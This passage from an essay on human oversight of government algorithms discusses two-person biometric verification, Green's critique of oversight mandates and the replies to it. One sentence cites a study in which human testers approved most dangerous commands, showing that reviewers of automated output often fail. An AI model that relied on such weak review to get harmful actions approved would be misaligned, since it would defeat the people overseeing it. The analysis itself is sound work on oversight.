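A more specific rule requires two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, although EU or national lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Suppose each person accepts 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. If the same resemblance misleads both, as one did with four examiners in the Mayfield case, the figure could be close to 10%. Gardner, Kelley and Pan, in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, found that verification did little to reduce errors in fingerprint tests. An agency could measure how much its second check helps by planting look-alikes and recording each person's answers separately.

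### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they assume reviewers can reliably tell good output from bad. People often cannot, and in those cases a duty to review the output will not prevent harm. Green thinks the duty can even make matters worse, because it reassures the public about flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who approved the result. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a say before adopting the algorithm.

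The face-matching and lie-detection experiments support Green's premise, and so does Anthropic's study, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But child-protection workers in Allegheny County compensated for many of the faulty scores, and a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm. Defenders of oversight can reply that ability depends on the task, the person and the information available, so the law should improve these conditions instead of giving up on review. Osborne takes this position on forensic work in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*. Osborne accepts that oversight can become "more symbolic than meaningful" and argues that reviewers need the authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool.

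This reply is weaker than it looks, because Green does not claim that people always fail. Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, and an agency whose reviewers are good at the job should be able to meet it. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen when there is no evidence either way. Under Green's proposal the agency could not use the system yet, whereas a law that requires only the means of oversight would allow it to.

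Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses a benefit may want someone to hear their side and explain the decision, even if the reviewer corrects few errors. This is a good reason to keep a human involved, but it does not justify telling the public that the reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. It also does not answer Green's worry that reviewers may be blamed for errors they lacked the time or information to find.

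Reviewers may be more careful in a trial before adoption than in everyday work, and override precision changes whenever the machine changes. An agency that followed Green's proposal would therefore have to repeat the test after launch and after each major update.
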